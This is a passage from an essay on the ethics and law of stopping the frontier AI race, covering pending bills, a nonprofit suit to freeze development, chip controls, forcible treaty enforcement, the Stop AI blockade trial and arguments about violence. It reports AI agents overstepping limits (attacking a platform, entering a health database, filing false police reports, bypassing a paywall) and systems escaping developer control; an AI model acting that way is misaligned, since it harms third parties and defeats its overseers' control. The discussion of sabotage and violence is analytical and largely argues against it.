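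SAFE is also the only one that deals directly with the pace of the race. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capability, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them, and require human oversight of AI research. That is close to the binding rule that developers say they need. Hashim and colleagues see delay as its main weakness, because most of its provisions would not apply for eighteen months. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

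None of these bills is law. The new Senate majority is four votes short of the sixty it would need to end a filibuster, and Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. On 3 December he instead signed a bill that speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which the White House says will help companies build more data centres. AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* explains that the law limits who can sue over environmental reviews and makes it harder for courts to block construction. The law also requires new data centres to plan to pay for any added electricity demand. Its limits on lawsuits weaken one lawful way to slow the race, which is to challenge construction in court.

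### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, after Congress had not acted, four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceX Super Intelligence. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as the fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing the five companies through seven legal entities. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026), a notice on the legal site Just Security, describes the suit as an attempt to freeze frontier development over cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

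The legal basis is section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The complaint runs to 63 pages and, by Bot Mutiny's account, names five practices as unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors
- building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
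- putting advanced systems into use although they could cause a catastrophe
- putting into use systems that break into other people's computers
- putting into use systems that can get away from the people who built them

The plaintiffs also say that this conduct is a public nuisance, a harm to the community's health or safety. According to Athrappully, they argue that it violates California's policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing nuisances and protecting computers from intrusion. They cite a California law that bars AI developers from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

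The complaint cites both incidents and the developers' own statements. It says that OpenAI took days to discover that its swarm of agents had attacked an outside platform in July, and that other agents got into an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a securities filing from that week in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. The filing matters for prevention in particular, because compensation is no substitute if nobody could pay for the harm.

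The plaintiffs want an order that bars the defendants from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most capable one on the day of filing. A second order would stop them from using AI to carry out or direct research on more capable systems without human control. According to EconoTimes, the complaint blames competition for pushing companies towards more capable AI. The plaintiffs therefore treat competition, which developers cite as their excuse, as a reason for the court to step in. This is consistent because they want the court to restrain the companies, not to send anyone to prison.

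Meta declined to comment, and the other defendants didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the allegations.

The plaintiffs may find the order much harder to win than the argument about risk. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentary on the complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control failures substantial but doubts that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technology. He also objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control. Nobody can fully predict aircraft or medicines either, but we use them because people can test and monitor the risks. Private plaintiffs must also show at the start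 that they have lost money or property to use this statute, which is presumably why the plaintiffs say in the complaint that Irreplaceable had to move resources from other work to deal with AI. A court could accept that and still consider it a weak basis for an order that affects the whole world.

The plaintiffs' authority is open to question too. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reprints their press release, in which Irreplaceable's director says that most Americans feel they have lost control over their lives and demand accountability. Nobody elected the four groups to speak for most Americans, but they are asking a judge to apply a statute that a legislature passed, rather than imposing their own judgement on the companies. The companies can answer, and either side can appeal. That gives the groups a better claim to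 act for a divided public than a group that blocked a data centre would have, though a judge hearing one case is badly placed to weigh the cures that a freeze would delay.

If the plaintiffs won, the order would remove some of the pressure, because the five companies could no longer overtake each other. It wouldn't bind developers the plaintiffs didn't sue, including those in China. It would also seem to freeze each company at its current level, which would be much easier for the leader to accept than for the company in last place.

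Suits against a single developer do worse by this measure. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The Hindustan Times reports that the motion was still pending in November and that eight other states have since asked courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging a public nuisance and saying the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times in testing. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major laboratory had found.

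That reply is a poor defence, just as a driver caught speeding can't get off because others were speeding too. It is a better argument about prevention, because stopping one developer may only give another the lead, but it still supports adding defendants or passing a statute. OpenAI's spokesman had already told Florida that he wanted rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company", and Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of both companies repeated their calls for tighter rules on 30 November.

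### Sanctions and export controls against foreign developers

American legislators and judges cannot order a laboratory in Beijing to stop. Racing developers press this objection harder than any other, and governments have found it persuasive. According to the Hindustan Times, the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale partly because it fears losing ground to China.

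Governments can coerce foreign developers with export controls, which withhold goods those developers need, or go further with sanctions, which cut off trade or freeze assets. American policy on chips has been uneven. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and by 11 May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues report in their November survey. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres overseas. A week later it added seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the firms on it. Leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual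 defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

Withholding chips is one of the easier forms of coercion to defend. If the driver at gunpoint runs out of petrol, a garage owner who knows where she is heading may refuse to sell her more, and his refusal takes nothing that belongs to her. Cécile Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* (2018) defends some economic sanctions as a way to protect human rights. On a view like hers, the freedom to trade does not include trade that helps someone violate other people's rights. If a developer has no right to impose a catastrophic risk on strangers, those strangers have no duty to sell it the chips it would use to do so.

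However, a ban that keeps chips from a racing developer may also keep them from a hospital in Shanghai that has no part in the race and wants to read scans faster. Broad sanctions do far more of this kind of harm. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s impoverished ordinary people who had no say in what Saddam Hussein did, and critics have compared such measures to a siege.

James Pattison has defended sanctions against critics who say that they are indiscriminate, or that they use the suffering of innocent people to put pressure on a government. He thinks these objections are overstated and that sanctions have to be compared with the real alternatives, which may be war or letting the wrong continue. The comparison is fair, but its result depends on the case. Chip controls compare well because they would work even if no civilian suffered, and the hospital's loss is a side effect that a licence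 could reduce. A general embargo intended to make Chinese citizens angry with their government would work only through their suffering. Only an extraordinary danger could justify it, and there is little reason to think it would stop a laboratory.

A more basic difficulty arises when the state imposing the controls is also racing. American leaders say they can't slow down because of China, and Chinese leaders can say the same about the United States. Each state has good reason to fear the other, because the other's fear keeps it racing. Each is in effect forcing the other to continue, and the race endangers the people of both countries.

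Neither state can excuse itself by citing pressure that it helps to create, just as a miner who brought down the shaft can't plead the shortage of air. Each state could also relieve the pressure that the other feels. The endangered public has lost none of its rights, whichever state started the race.

A racing state may still sometimes restrain its rival, because hypocrisy undermines a person's standing to blame others but not their permission to prevent serious harm. If a man who beats his own children lectures his neighbour about hitting his, the neighbour can reasonably tell him to mind his own conduct. But if the neighbour is about to kill a child, the man may stop him, and nobody would want him to hesitate.

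A racing state can't show that its controls on a rival are necessary while it has a milder option that a bystander lacks, which is to offer to stop if the rival does. Until it has made a serious offer, with inspections that the rival could accept, it can't easily claim that harm to the rival's population is unavoidable. Controls that it imposes while urging its own developers on look more like an attempt to win the race than a defence against it. If the rival refuses such an offer, the same controls are much easier to justify.

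States that aren't racing are in a stronger position. Their people are endangered by both sides, they put nobody under pressure to race, and some have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government made sales to every country depend on the same safety rules, neither superpower could complain that the rules favoured the other. Both could retaliate severely against the Dutch, which is probably why no government has tried it.

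### Enforcing a treaty by force

A treaty between the racing states would do internationally what a statute does at home, and some people think it would need to be backed by force. In a 2023 essay in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and should fear a conventional conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how the threat of force could work without a treaty. They argued that a state close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missiles, and that this expectation could deter states from seeking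 dominance.

The best argument for threatening force to uphold an agreement is that cheaters benefit when nobody enforces it. Domestic law rests on force too, and if the threat is credible, nobody may ever have to carry it out. A signatory also has less reason to complain than a non-signatory, because it accepted the terms in advance and gained from the others' restraint.

A country that never signed a treaty has not agreed to its terms, and it may honestly think that its data centre is safe. Under the United Nations Charter, other states may attack it only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. A training run is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense, and the United States and China can each veto Council action, so an attack would be unlawful in the cases where people would most want one.

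Critics also doubt that threats of sabotage would deter anyone. Soon after Hendrycks and his co-authors published, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Outsiders can easily detect a missile launch, but they would struggle to tell how close a laboratory is to a dangerous system, and developers can copy a model's files to another site before an attack. A state that expected a strike might hide its work or hurry to finish it. Some historians think that Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme.

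The arithmetic depends heavily on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strike on a nuclear power's data centre has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 500 million people, or 5 million expected deaths. If the training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, the strike averts at most 10,000 expected deaths, and it would be monstrous. If the run has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion of us, and the strike removes 70 per cent of that danger, it averts 56 million. The case for a strike therefore depends on the probability of extinction, the figure on which experts disagree most. A strike that only delayed the work for a year or two would also remove much less than 70 per cent of the danger. Whichever estimate is right, the strike would kill people in and around the data centre, most of whom decide nothing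 about the race.

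## Are blockades and other civil disobedience a form of public self-defence?

People who think their governments are doing too little can obstruct a developer themselves. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent international ban on AI development, chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. One of them, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for it in August 2026. She said she had wanted to sound the alarm, and she also pleaded in court that the blockade was necessary to prevent a catastrophe. The claim that it was a message needs different support from the claim that it was a kind of defence.

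### Addressing the public and stopping a threat

John Rawls gave the best-known account of law-breaking as a form of communication in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism* (Manson, 2024) summarises his view that civil disobedience is public, non-violent and conscientious, and aims to change the law. Protesters turn to it only when legal means have failed, and they willingly submit to arrest. These conditions help fellow citizens see the protest as an appeal to shared principles. Violence would make it seem like a threat, and accepting the penalty shows that the protesters object to a particular injustice, not to the whole legal system.

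Later philosophers have relaxed the conditions. Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) emphasises the protesters' sincere effort to communicate, so a protest without advance notice, or even one involving some force, can still qualify as civil disobedience. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert or offensive law-breaking can also be justified, and that citizens sometimes have a duty to resist. One of her grounds is the Samaritan duty to save people in peril when doing so places little burden on us. Arridge (2023), in *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?*, points out that the Samaritan duty applies even when nobody wrongfully caused the peril, whereas defending others requires a victim of wrongful harm.

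Suppose marchers sit down in a road and delay a nurse on her way to work. She isn't liable to anything, because she has threatened nobody. If the march is permissible, it is because the delay is short, the message matters, and a democracy should put up with some disruption. This justification doesn't require that she or anyone else has lost a right.

People who block a company's door to stop its work need a stronger claim than people who do so to communicate. Like the bystander who lowers a barrier in front of the driver acting at gunpoint, they deliberately take away the company's freedom to act. This does the company no wrong if it is liable to that much force. Otherwise, they need a lesser-evil justification. The case for a defensive blockade therefore depends on whether the developer poses an unjust threat and has only an excuse for it. People may hold a communicative blockade even outside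 a company that is doing nothing wrong.

A protest meant to send a message succeeds if people hear the message, even if the police clear the doorway within the hour, but a protest meant as defence succeeds only if it reduces the danger. It makes sense for a protester with a message to accept punishment, but a bystander who has rightly lowered the barrier has no reason to.

### What sabotage of pipelines has to do with it

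Philosophers have developed the defensive argument furthest in writing about fossil fuels. Arridge and Manson both discuss sabotage, which is harder to justify than sitting in a doorway, and neither writes about AI. But their work explains what people must establish to claim that they are defending the public.

Arridge's argument has five premises:

1. Runaway climate change will do severe harm to many people, now and in the future.
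2. Some agents, such as large oil companies, wrongly and culpably contribute a great deal to it.
3. Anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others is liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate.
4. The victims, or people acting for them, then have a permission to inflict that harm.
5. Damage to such a company's property can be both effective and proportionate.

Arridge concludes that sabotage of this kind is *pro tanto* justified, meaning that there is a moral reason for it that other considerations may outweigh. For example, if breaking an attacker's finger would also badly injure a bystander, the victim may have to refrain, although the attacker is still liable.

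Arridge deliberately keeps the third premise modest, noting that all the main accounts of liability accept it. This makes the argument more secure when applied to oil companies but less useful against a racing AI developer. If pressure from rivals completely excused a developer, the argument would not apply to it, and the developer's opponents would have to rely on an account that allows liability without blame.

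Arridge considers a company that blames the economic system for limiting its choices, and replies that the largest companies are "doubly culpable" because they help to create that system, partly by lobbying. AI developers who race also help to create the pressure they complain about, but some have been asking governments for rules that would relieve it, unlike oil companies that lobbied against green legislation. Arridge's reply therefore applies most strongly to a developer that blames competition while resisting a rule to limit it.

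Arridge also replaces the necessity requirement with a weaker efficacy requirement. In the case Feathered Foe, you can stop an attacker by hitting him hard, which is almost certain to work, or by tickling his cheek with a feather, which will work only because he happens to be very ticklish, a fact you can't know. Arridge thinks a strict necessity condition would absurdly forbid the blow, and suggests that activists may likewise skip peaceful campaigning if it is less likely to succeed.

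The case doesn't justify dropping the necessity condition, which already takes the chance of success into account. From the victim's point of view, the feather is much less likely to work than the blow. The same condition would permit activists to skip peaceful campaigning if they had good evidence that obstruction works better. Arridge offers little such evidence, and says that whether sabotage works in general is an empirical question the argument can't settle. Sabotage might stop a harmful activity directly, or discourage investment by making it riskier.

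Manson keeps the necessity condition and adds four more from just war theory: a just cause, a reasonable chance of success, proportionality, and discrimination, which here means activists may target property but never people. Manson argues killing would almost never be necessary, because the damage nearly always depends on some object activists could target instead. If the line between property and people can't be defended, Manson would rather condemn all sabotage than allow murder.

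Manson is most troubled by the objection that sabotage is undemocratic. Legislatures have permitted these activities through procedures that treat citizens as equals, and a saboteur seems to force a private opinion on everyone else. Manson answers that saboteurs may rely only on values that nobody may reject, such as the basic human right to life. A majority has no authority to vote that right away, so saboteurs who protect it aren't imposing a private opinion.

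This answer doesn't resolve most of the dispute over AI. People who support frontier development value human life too, but they disagree with Stop AI about how likely the technology is to end it, and appealing to a shared value can't settle that disagreement. Climate activists can point to a broad scientific consensus about the harm, while opponents of AI can cite warnings from some experts, including some of the developers, but other experts are confident about the technology.

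Arridge briefly answers two other objections. Sabotage may injure bystanders, but Arridge sees no reason in principle why careful planning couldn't reduce that risk. Sabotage may also raise the price of oil, which would hurt the poorest most. Arridge replies that other people's decisions come between the sabotage and the price rise, and that future generations may gain more. The first half of that reply is risky to use in defending action against AI developers, because the developers could say the same about every harm their rivals or customers go on to do.

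### The blockade of OpenAI

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* summarises the trial evidence about the blockade. The protesters fastened the chain with a large padlock. OpenAI called 911, and the officers who came told the group that they were on private property but could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

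Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanours under the California Penal Code: interfering with a business (section 602.1(a)), trespassing with intent to interfere with a business (602(k)), unlawful assembly (407) and refusing to disperse at a riot (409). Since 2024 the police had arrested several members of Stop AI at blockades and other protests, but she was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

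Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that on the day she was due in court, Kaufmyn said her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would plead necessity. To support the plea, the defence had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI. Kaufmyn had cited his remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but her team hoped to issue it again. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence and less if he didn't. Outside, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

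The defence called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about uncontrolled AI. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest*, he argued that developers should have to provide rigorous safety guarantees before building more capable systems. The jury still found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, and the San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026.

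Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count, interference with a business, "because of first amendment issues", as Mishaan put it in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day in custody counted as two. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her week in jail on 14 August, aged 69. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order, but no report mentions an appeal against the conviction.

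It isn't certain that the judge instructed the jurors on necessity, and the prosecutor's release doesn't mention the plea. Krueger said afterwards that the jury "rejected" it, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* and IBTimes UK. Russell's testimony also suggests that the jurors considered the plea, since a judge who had excluded it would have had less reason to let an expert on AI risk testify. But the judge might have allowed the testimony to help the jurors understand the defendant's motives. If the jurors did consider necessity, they thought that she had failed to prove at least one part of it, but the guilty verdict doesn't show which.

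### The necessity defence in court

A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Lawyers call this defence necessity, and it is usually a justification rather than an excuse, because the hiker did the right thing. In California, the defendant must prove that each of the six elements in the state's standard jury instruction is more likely true than not.

| What the defendant must show | How the OpenAI blockade fares |
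|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Doubtful, because she feared systems that nobody had yet built |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Doubtful, because the police offered her the pavement |
| Her act didn't create a greater danger than the one she avoided | Probably met, though a chained door can trap people in a fire |
| She actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm | Plausible, given what she was willing to suffer for it |
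| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Doubtful, because blocking a door doesn't stop a training run |
| She didn't substantially contribute to the emergency | Met |

The most obvious difficulty is showing that there is an emergency. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a Stop AI protester who claimed a right to stop "an imminent threat to our lives". In February 2025 the group could cite alarming predictions but no particular system about to cause a disaster. British judges have rejected climate protesters' defences for similar reasons. The campaigning outlet The Canary reports that, in a case about damage to display screens at Heathrow, the judge ruled out both necessity and self-defence because the threat from climate change was not proximate enough and the action was too far removed from it. In another trial, of Just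 Stop Oil activists, a judge withdrew necessity from all the defendants, and self-defence from one of them because there was "no immediate threat". The Canary says the jury therefore heard no expert scientific evidence, so Kaufmyn's defence got further than theirs.

Protesters who act now can also point to the attack by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 and to Amodei's warning. On 10 August 2026, police removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Anyone prosecuted over a protest like that would have a better case than Kaufmyn on the element of emergency, because a court asks what was reasonable to believe at the time of the act.

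But lawful alternatives have also multiplied. By late 2026 opponents of the race could support several bills in Congress, vote in the midterms or donate to a lawsuit seeking to freeze frontier development. They can reply that none of this has stopped any developer. Guido Reichstadter, another member of Stop AI, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters without getting an answer from Amodei. But courts generally ask whether a lawful alternative was available, and one can be available even if it fails. Kaufmyn has said that the group is turning to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". That is sensible politics, but a prosecutor would quote it as evidence that the group had a lawful alternative.

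The third weak point is whether the act could prevent the harm. California's instruction doesn't list this as a separate element, but a reasonable person wouldn't think an act necessary to prevent a harm if it couldn't prevent it. Federal courts make the requirement explicit. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the necessity defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law other than the one they object to. The decision doesn't bind California's own courts, but its reasoning would count against Kaufmyn, who wasn't protesting the law of trespass.

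Supporters of the necessity defence often cite a Boston case against thirteen people who had tried to block a gas pipeline in the West Roxbury neighbourhood. In March 2018, after hearing short statements from the defendants, Judge Mary Ann Driscoll found them not responsible by reason of necessity. But prosecutors had already reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, roughly like traffic tickets, so no jury sat and nobody tested the elements of the defence at a full trial. The ruling was a success for the defendants, but it wasn't a criminal acquittal, and no other court has to follow it.

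Other successes are also incomplete. Manson describes the Valve Turners, five activists who shut off pipelines carrying oil from Canada in 2016. Of the courts in their four cases, only Minnesota's allowed a necessity defence. The prosecution appealed and lost, but the trial judge then acquitted the defendants before they could present the defence. Manson also cites six activists who damaged the Kingsnorth power station in England and won an acquittal in 2008 by arguing that coal would damage more property around the world. They relied on lawful excuse, a statutory defence for protecting property that is narrower than necessity.

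The developer's excuse doesn't affect a protester's necessity defence. Necessity compares the harm the defendant did with the harm she was trying to prevent, whether the danger came from a blizzard, a villain or a company under pressure. A justification for the developer could matter a great deal, however, because if racing makes everyone safer, obstructing it doesn't prevent a greater harm. A plea of defence of others would fail before either question arose, because the developer isn't using force against anyone in the legal sense.

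### Can a blockade that stops nothing be a defence?

The blockade of OpenAI's office took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, and the police cut the chain that day. OpenAI's models run in data centres elsewhere, so the blockade is unlikely to have delayed any of them. Manson writes that "futile defense is no defense at all." By this test, throwing soup at the glass over a Van Gogh is not defence because it protects nobody, and the same seems true of sitting outside an office at the weekend.

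Manson's own solution is to treat a small act as a necessary part of a larger strategy. Small contributions could add up to protection, much as the helpers' litres of water add up to a drowning in the Bathtub case. If a hundred blockades made a company lose fifty working days, a regulator might have time to finish testing a dangerous model, and each group could claim some of the credit. But this works only if the other groups take part and somebody uses the delay to protect people. About twenty people came to each of Kaufmyn's press conferences. Stop AI could hope that its example would spread, but that hope doesn't give it a reasonable chance of success.

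A token blockade might also defend something other than life. Daniel Statman has argued that a victim who can't escape and will certainly lose may still fight back to defend her honour. Krueger's complaint that the public has to "lie down and take it" appeals to a similar idea. That idea may explain why people admire Kaufmyn, but Statman's victim has an attacker in front of her, while most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill do not yet know whether anyone is attacking them.

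Kaufmyn's talk of sounding the alarm suggests a better comparison, with a passer-by who breaks a shop window to reach a fire alarm. Breaking the glass doesn't put out the fire, and the shopkeeper isn't liable to harm. The passer-by has a lesser-evil justification, and someone should pay for the window. A protester could give the same justification for inconveniencing OpenAI for a few hours, whether or not the company has an excuse. She would still have to show that the alarm was likely to bring help and that she couldn't have raised it by protesting on the pavement. Newspapers in several countries covered her jail term, and this attention to Stop AI is some evidence for her. But much of it came from the trial and the punishment, as one would expect of an act of communication. The judge's reason for dropping the interference charge also had to do with free speech.

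A blockade that stopped a racing developer would meet Manson's test of success, but it would face the full democratic objection. If a hundred people kept a frontier laboratory shut for a year, they would be making a decision for millions who disagree with them, some of whom are waiting for a medicine, and nobody could appeal to a court before it took effect. Twenty people protesting on the pavement would not be taking that decision away from everyone else.

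## Does the argument permit private violence?

People who chain a door shut hurt nobody. Some critics say, however, that anyone who thinks racing developers endanger humanity should approve of far worse, because a victim may injure or kill an attacker when nothing milder will work. They have something like this argument in mind:

1. Racers unjustly threaten everyone's lives, and the people who run them are liable to defensive force.
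2. The more lives a threat endangers, the more force is proportionate, and this threat endangers all of them.
3. A stranger may defend a victim, just as the victim may defend herself.
4. So any private citizen may attack the people who run racing developers, and even kill them.

Critics usually offer this argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a belief by deriving something absurd from it. Since 4 is appalling, they infer that the danger must be imaginary, or that the people who warn of it don't mean what they say.

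Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026 and then made threats at the company's headquarters, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder, and his lawyer says he was in a mental health crisis. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that groups warning about AI condemned the violence. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI, a campaign group, said the suspect had joined its online forum but had no role in the group. If the critics are right, these statements contradict the campaigners' own beliefs.

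### What an absurd conclusion can refute

Deriving something absurd shows that at least one premise is false, but not which one. The argument combines a prediction about what AI systems may do with a moral theory about whom people may harm. Our horror at killing executives is evidence against the theory, or against the way the critics apply it. It is not evidence about the prediction, because how dangerous AI systems are doesn't depend on the moral implications of that danger. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, ridicules rejecting the prediction on the basis of its moral implications for this reason. If that inference were sound, no claim that somebody could use to argue for violence would ever have been true.

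The accusation that people who fear AI must be insincere if they don't use violence also fails. As Yudkowsky points out, people who feared in 1945 that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war didn't attack the owners of uranium-mining companies. They knew that such attacks wouldn't stop governments from wanting bombs, so they worked on international agreements instead.

The argument also has a gap. Liability and high stakes don't justify unnecessary force, and force that would do nothing to avert a harm can't be necessary to avert it. Critics of the campaigners tend to assume that violence would work.

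### The same dispute about animals

Philosophers have argued similarly about animal rights. Hereth (2019), in *The Resurrection of Radical Pacifism*, describes Nour, a seventeen-year-old with a summer job at a zoo. To save money, the zoo has told her to kill some healthy pigs tonight, and activists can save them only by killing her. If pigs have rights as strong as ours, Nour resembles an executioner at a prison full of innocent people, and the activists seem permitted to kill her. Opponents of animal rights conclude that pigs have no such rights. Hereth calls this the Militancy Objection.

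The argument against animal rights is better than the one about AI, because the claim that animals have rights is itself a moral claim, and a repugnant moral implication can count against it. Even so, the inference is risky. Recognising the rights of slaves made an enormous number of people liable to force, because so many took part in slavery, but that was no reason to deny that slaves had rights.

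Several replies to the Militancy Objection don't help people who worry about AI. A defender of animals can say that a pig loses less by dying than a person does, so killing Nour would be disproportionate. (Hereth answers that this may be true of one pig but not of many.) That reply doesn't carry over to AI, because the victims of an AI catastrophe would be human. Another reply is that Nour may not realise that pigs have rights. Hereth imagines a kidnapper who sincerely believes that nobody else exists, and who would free her victim at once if she changed her mind. The victim may surely still resist her. Anyone who thinks that the public may resist an excused racer already accepts that people may resist someone who has an excuse.

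Other replies appeal to the results of violence. Mark Rowlands, writing about animals, and Christopher Tollefsen, writing about abortion, reject militancy because it is unlikely to achieve its aims. Christopher Kaczor, also writing about abortion, warns that vigilantes cause worse injustices by breaking down social order. Hereth objects that neither point applies to Nour's case. Killing her would save the pigs and, by stipulation, cause no wider disorder, yet it still seems wrong, so the bad results of militancy can't be the whole explanation.

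This is a good objection, but Nour's case differs from an attack on an AI company. Rowlands distinguishes rescuing a victim from trying to change society. Someone who sees an owner beating a slave can step in and end the beating, while persuading the country to abolish slavery would come too late for that slave. Killing Nour would be a rescue. Attacking an AI executive would rescue nobody, because it would leave everyone in as much danger as before. It could help only by changing what companies and governments do.

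### Would an attack make anyone safer?

Yudkowsky argues that private violence would not save the public. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down tomorrow, its owners would replace him. If a government ruined one developer, the others would buy the chips it would have used. Many researchers are looking for the next advance, so if one of them never found it, another would find something else a few months later. In his view, stopping 5 per cent of the research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5 per cent of the victims.

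He compares the attacker to a parent who wonders how sure she must be that her child has cancer before she starts killing puppies. It doesn't matter how sure she is, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter on the essay replied that this wouldn't persuade people tempted by violence, because they think they are removing one of the causes of the danger, and suggested comparing the attacker to a man who kills smokers so that his daughter's cancer won't come back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers wouldn't help her.

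Replaceability can matter here even though it didn't protect racers from liability, because whether people are liable to harm is a separate question from whether harming them would help. The victim in the Bathtub case may kill one of the helpers if that lets her escape, but if another man would immediately pick up the dead man's bucket, killing the helper wouldn't help her escape.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against people who are less pessimistic than he is. Someone who thinks the danger is 5 per cent, and that a few more months of safety research would reduce it, has a reason to value delay. But an attack might not delay development, and it might speed it up. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists ways an attack could backfire. Developers might move their work to more secure places, cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security risks. Executives who feared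 for their lives might hurry. Governments might make decisions about AI in private, and China might refuse to deal with a movement it associated with terrorism. Hospitals and emergency services use the same cloud providers as AI companies, so damage to computers could also kill people who had no part in the race.

Most of this list is conjecture. Commenters objected that violence would probably come from a separate faction, and that militant environmentalists don't seem to have done much harm to the mainstream movement. They may be right about the stigma. But an attacker needs good evidence that his attack would reduce the danger, and a list of plausible ways it could increase the danger is enough to show that he lacks it.

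He also has to show that lawful means are less likely to succeed than violence. Even if a year of lawful campaigning had only a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of slowing the race, necessity would rule out violence unless violence had a better chance. The loss of an executive's life would still count against it then.

### Studies of violent and non-violent protest

Violence might work indirectly, by drawing attention to a cause or frightening governments into acting. Social scientists have studied related questions, mostly how protest affects public support.

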